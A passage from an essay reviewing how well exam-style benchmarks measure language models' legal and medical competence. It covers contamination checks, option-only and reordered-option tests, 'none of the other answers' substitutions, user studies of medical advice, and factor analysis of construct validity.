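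A score of 298 is enough to pass in any state that uses the exam, whichever percentile is right. The percentile compares GPT-4 with people, and settling it wouldn't show whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. Martínez gives several reasons to doubt that the exam can show this. It covers general rules instead of the law of any one state, lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work, and a model trained on so much text is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

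### Papers that the model has not seen

A good test for recall uses questions written after the model's training ended. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) came close to this with a model for Japanese law. The model scored 129, 120 and 130 out of 175 on the multiple-choice papers of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 bar exams, for which the pass marks were 93, 81 and 99. Successful human candidates averaged 126.2 in 2026.

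Shin calls the three exam papers clean because none was in the fine-tuning data. But XLaw-JP-27B is adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released after the 2026 exam without disclosing its training data. Shin acknowledges that even the newest exam paper could be in Qwen's training data.

If the base model had memorized past papers, it should do better on the ones that have been online longest. Answering from memory, it averaged 83.4 points on the papers from 2019 to 2023, and scored 79 on the 2024 paper and 88 on the 2026 paper. These scores show no sign that it does better on older papers. But the check could easily miss an advantage of 10 points, because the same system's score on one paper varies by 10 to 16 points between runs. Papers also differ in difficulty. Human candidates averaged 102.1 points in 2025 and 118.1 in 2026, so subtracting each year's human average from the model's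 score would make the comparison fairer.

Better evidence is that the base model's scores rose by 17 points on the 2026 paper and 25 on the 2024 paper when a search program gave it relevant statutes and summaries of judgments. A model that had memorized the answer keys would have gained much less.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' scores on older and newer papers from the science entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the May 2025 paper than on papers from 2019 to 2024, o3 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower. With 190 items from the 2025 exam, any one of these drops could be due to chance, and that exam may also have been harder. Recall therefore seems to have added a few points at most.

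Examiners can also write new questions, as the Thai examiners did for the essay study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. They finished the questions and official answers before anyone answered them, so no model could have found either online. Searching for copies is less reliable. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* found no exact match between 199 Bangladeshi bar questions and the questions used for fine-tuning, but such a search can't cover the data from a model's original training.

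### Right answers without the question

Gemini 2.5 Flash could often choose the right option in MMLU's law tests without seeing the question, either because the wording of the options revealed it or because the model had memorized the items. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Anyone who knows the civil code will recognize the correct phrase without seeing the question.

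Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, eight times for each item, and removed the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the questions, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent under the same condition. Assuming GPT-5.6 guessed at random when the options gave no clue, it could answer about 35 percent of these items from the options alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well, but 14 of the 18 models tested gained 3 points or less from the options after correction for their bias toward particular answer letters.

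The commission that selects Ukraine's judges published these questions and answers in July 2024, so models could have been recalling them. To test for this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to supply its wording. Knowledge of the law is little help here because examiners invent the wrong options. On 406 suitable items, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word 8.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 6.4 percent of the time.

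These models had probably been trained on some of the questions. But when the question was withheld, they did no better on items whose wrong option they could reproduce than on other items. Gemini scored 3 points lower on those items, with a margin of about 17 points either way, so recall may still have a modest effect. GPT-5.6, which gained the most from the options, was not tested this way.

Knowing which statements sound like Ukrainian law is real legal knowledge, but clients don't give lawyers four statements to choose from. Examiners can keep models from answering from the options alone by putting the statements in the question and using options such as "i and iii". All the four-choice items in LEXam, a set of law school exam questions, have this form, and models that saw only the options scored at chance on them.

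### Changing the words or the order

Rewording a question makes memorized text less useful. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on law questions fell 19.8 points when the wording changed, compared with 5.1 points in mathematics and 2.1 in history. The paper attributes these drops to contamination, because they seemed larger in subjects whose questions were easier to find on the web.

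Law is a doubtful example of that pattern. The paper places it among the professional subjects, where a web search found only 12.7 percent of the questions, but its score fell exactly as much as the score for ethics. Ethics is grouped with philosophy, where the search found 66.7 percent of the questions. Small changes in wording can also alter the answer to a legal question, as the Ukrainian options about "minor" and "various" transactions show. A lawyer should confirm that each reworded question still has the same answer before anyone attributes a lower score to recall.

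Changing the order of the options is safer because it doesn't change the wording. *TCM-5CEval* (2025) gave models the same TCM questions in five orders and counted an answer only if it was right every time. Scores were bound to fall because this rule removes nearly all lucky guesses. The last column shows the expected score if removing lucky guesses were the only effect, assuming four options per question.

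| Model | Questions | Usual score | Right in all five orders | Expected without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exam | 92.0 | 84.4 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Non-drug therapy | 78.7 | 47.0 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | Classical literature | 49.2 | 29.8 | 32 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Classical literature | 33.1 | 8.4 | 11 |

GPT-4o and Mistral Small lost few points beyond those they had gained by guessing. DeepSeek-R1 lost 25 points more than guessing would explain, which means that many of its answers depended on the position of the options. A model that had memorized the text of the right option would pass this test easily, so the test is better at detecting unstable answers than at detecting recall.

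### Removing the right answer

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. Remembering the original answer no longer helps, because the model has to reject each remaining option. Habits learned from ordinary exams also mislead the model, since this option is rarely correct in them.

Early models did badly. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the new option more than 48.5 percent of the time. The others tended to pick whichever remaining option seemed least wrong.

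Replacing the correct option with "none of these" suits only questions with a definite answer. "At what age may a man marry in India?" still works with the options 18, 20, 22 and none of these. But if a question asks for the best formula for a patient, removing that formula may make the second-best one a defensible answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) sets out similar criteria, and its examples of unsuitable questions include some from international law and jurisprudence.

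The largest recent study comes from general medicine, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for Indian farming exams or TCM. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, changed 26,077 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. Depending on the question, a model had to:

- list the true statements instead of choosing a ready-made combination;
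- mark every correct answer;
- recognize that none of the options was correct;
- answer in its own words.

The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the changed questions in English and 31 points lower in Polish. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of contamination, so the original options probably helped the model in ways other than recall.

The changed questions are also harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90 percent of the time gets all five right only 59 percent of the time, and the original combinations would have let it rule out some errors. A model graded the written answers, which adds some uncertainty because its agreement with medical experts was a kappa of 0.65. Giving the changed questions to Polish doctors would show how much of the fall comes from the harder task.

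### From the exam to legal work

XLaw-JP-27B's results also show how far exam scores carry over to other legal tasks. Shin gave models contract clauses that the other side had proposed and asked them to list the risks each clause posed to their client, suggest points to negotiate and write a better version. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against checklists based on official commentary.

| Model | Bar exam 2026 (of 175) | Contract review, checklist points covered |
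|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | 47.5% |
| XLaw-JP-27B | 130 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (its base model) | 118 | 24.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 101 | 22.8% |
| LLM-jp-4.1 33B | 92 | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-Swallow 32B | 82 | 17.3% |

Models that did better on the exam mostly did better on contracts too. This modestly supports using exams to compare models, but general ability could explain the pattern equally well. The scores are not fully comparable, because Opus graded its own answers, and XLaw-JP-27B and its base model answered each exam question four times and gave their most common answer.

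Fine-tuning XLaw-JP-27B, mostly on its own correct answers to past exam questions, raised its exam score 12 points above the base model's. Its contract score dipped to 22 percent until Shin added a component trained on contracts. Similarly, training KrishokChat's model on questions from farming manuals helped it much less with farmers' own questions than with questions from the manuals. An exam score becomes a weaker guide to how well a model does other work as its developer trains it more for the exam.

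Without scores from human lawyers, it is hard to say how bad 24 percent is. Even Opus, which got almost full marks on the exam, covered less than half of the points.

### When people use the model

A model that performs well alone may still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in everyday medical situations, named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

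The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually a web search. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage each got right.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
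| Relevant condition: mentioned while talking with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Best action: model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Best action: participant's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose an action about as well as the participants who used models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants didn't benefit more from the models' knowledge for two reasons. They often left out important symptoms (16 of the 30 first messages that the researchers examined were incomplete), and they often didn't adopt the right suggestion when a model made one. Models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct, so participants had to choose among them without medical training.

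The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. This rule favors answers that name many conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The gap was much smaller for choosing an action, where this problem doesn't arise, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

The researchers also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions that mentioned the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on a topic where fewer than 20 percent of their users succeeded, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful advice, but weaker evidence that exam scores have no predictive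 value, because some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer changed the score by 17 points.

Replacing the participants with a model playing the patient didn't solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results in each scenario were at best weakly related to those of real people. A benchmark for farming or Ayurveda that used simulated users could therefore be just as misleading.

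The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but higher exam scores can't show this. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before a model advises the public. The study covers general medicine in Britain, where participants could describe symptoms in the language the models handle best.

Trained users may benefit more from a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. Their accuracy improved, but they sometimes relied on the model when it was wrong. The researchers had not warned them that some of its answers or citations were incorrect. A benchmark score for the model alone would not show either effect.

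### Can validity be measured?

Most benchmark makers don't collect evidence of this kind. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 53.4 percent of articles offered some evidence of construct validity, but that count is generous because it includes articles that offered only an argument that their design reflected what users want. Only 31.2 percent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

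*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns posted in February 2026, tries to measure validity from the scores themselves. It builds on factor analysis, which psychologists use to study personality and intelligence. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's scores on several tests, f its hidden abilities, L how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e the error. A program estimates the hidden abilities from the way scores rise and fall together across many models. If two tests of Indian law both depend on one ability, and a Hindi reading test depends on it much less, that is evidence that the law tests measure something of their own.

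When applied to language models' scores, ordinary factor analysis tends to find one large factor, which may mostly reflect the number of parameters. Kearns's thesis therefore makes abilities depend on model size. It also links abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve, since scores can't go above 100 percent. On 19 reasoning tasks, ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common. The new method split this factor into two main ones, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent.

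The curve seems to account for most of the split, although the thesis attributes it to the combination. A version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent. The full method's average error in predicting scores on unseen tasks was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Applying the method to Indian law could help show what an exam score measures. This would require scores from many models on the law exams, exams in other subjects, a Hindi reading test and practical work graded by lawyers.

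| Law exam scores rise and fall mostly with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' grades for practical work | The exam measures legal knowledge that the model can use |
| Farming and Ayurveda exam scores | It measures skill at Indian exams, or how many past papers the model has seen |
| Hindi reading scores | It measures command of Hindi |

The published results for BhashaBench V1 are not enough to show whether examination scores reflect competence or recall. They cover few models, many of them closely related, and include no practical work. An earlier factor analysis of 29 models, which the thesis reviews, reached only 0.70 on a measure of fit for which 0.90 is the usual minimum.

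Factor analysis also can't show what a factor represents. If developers who collected more Indian legal text also collected more past law exam papers, legal knowledge and recall would rise together and look like a single ability. Adding an exam paper written after all the models were released would help separate them, because no model could have memorized its questions.
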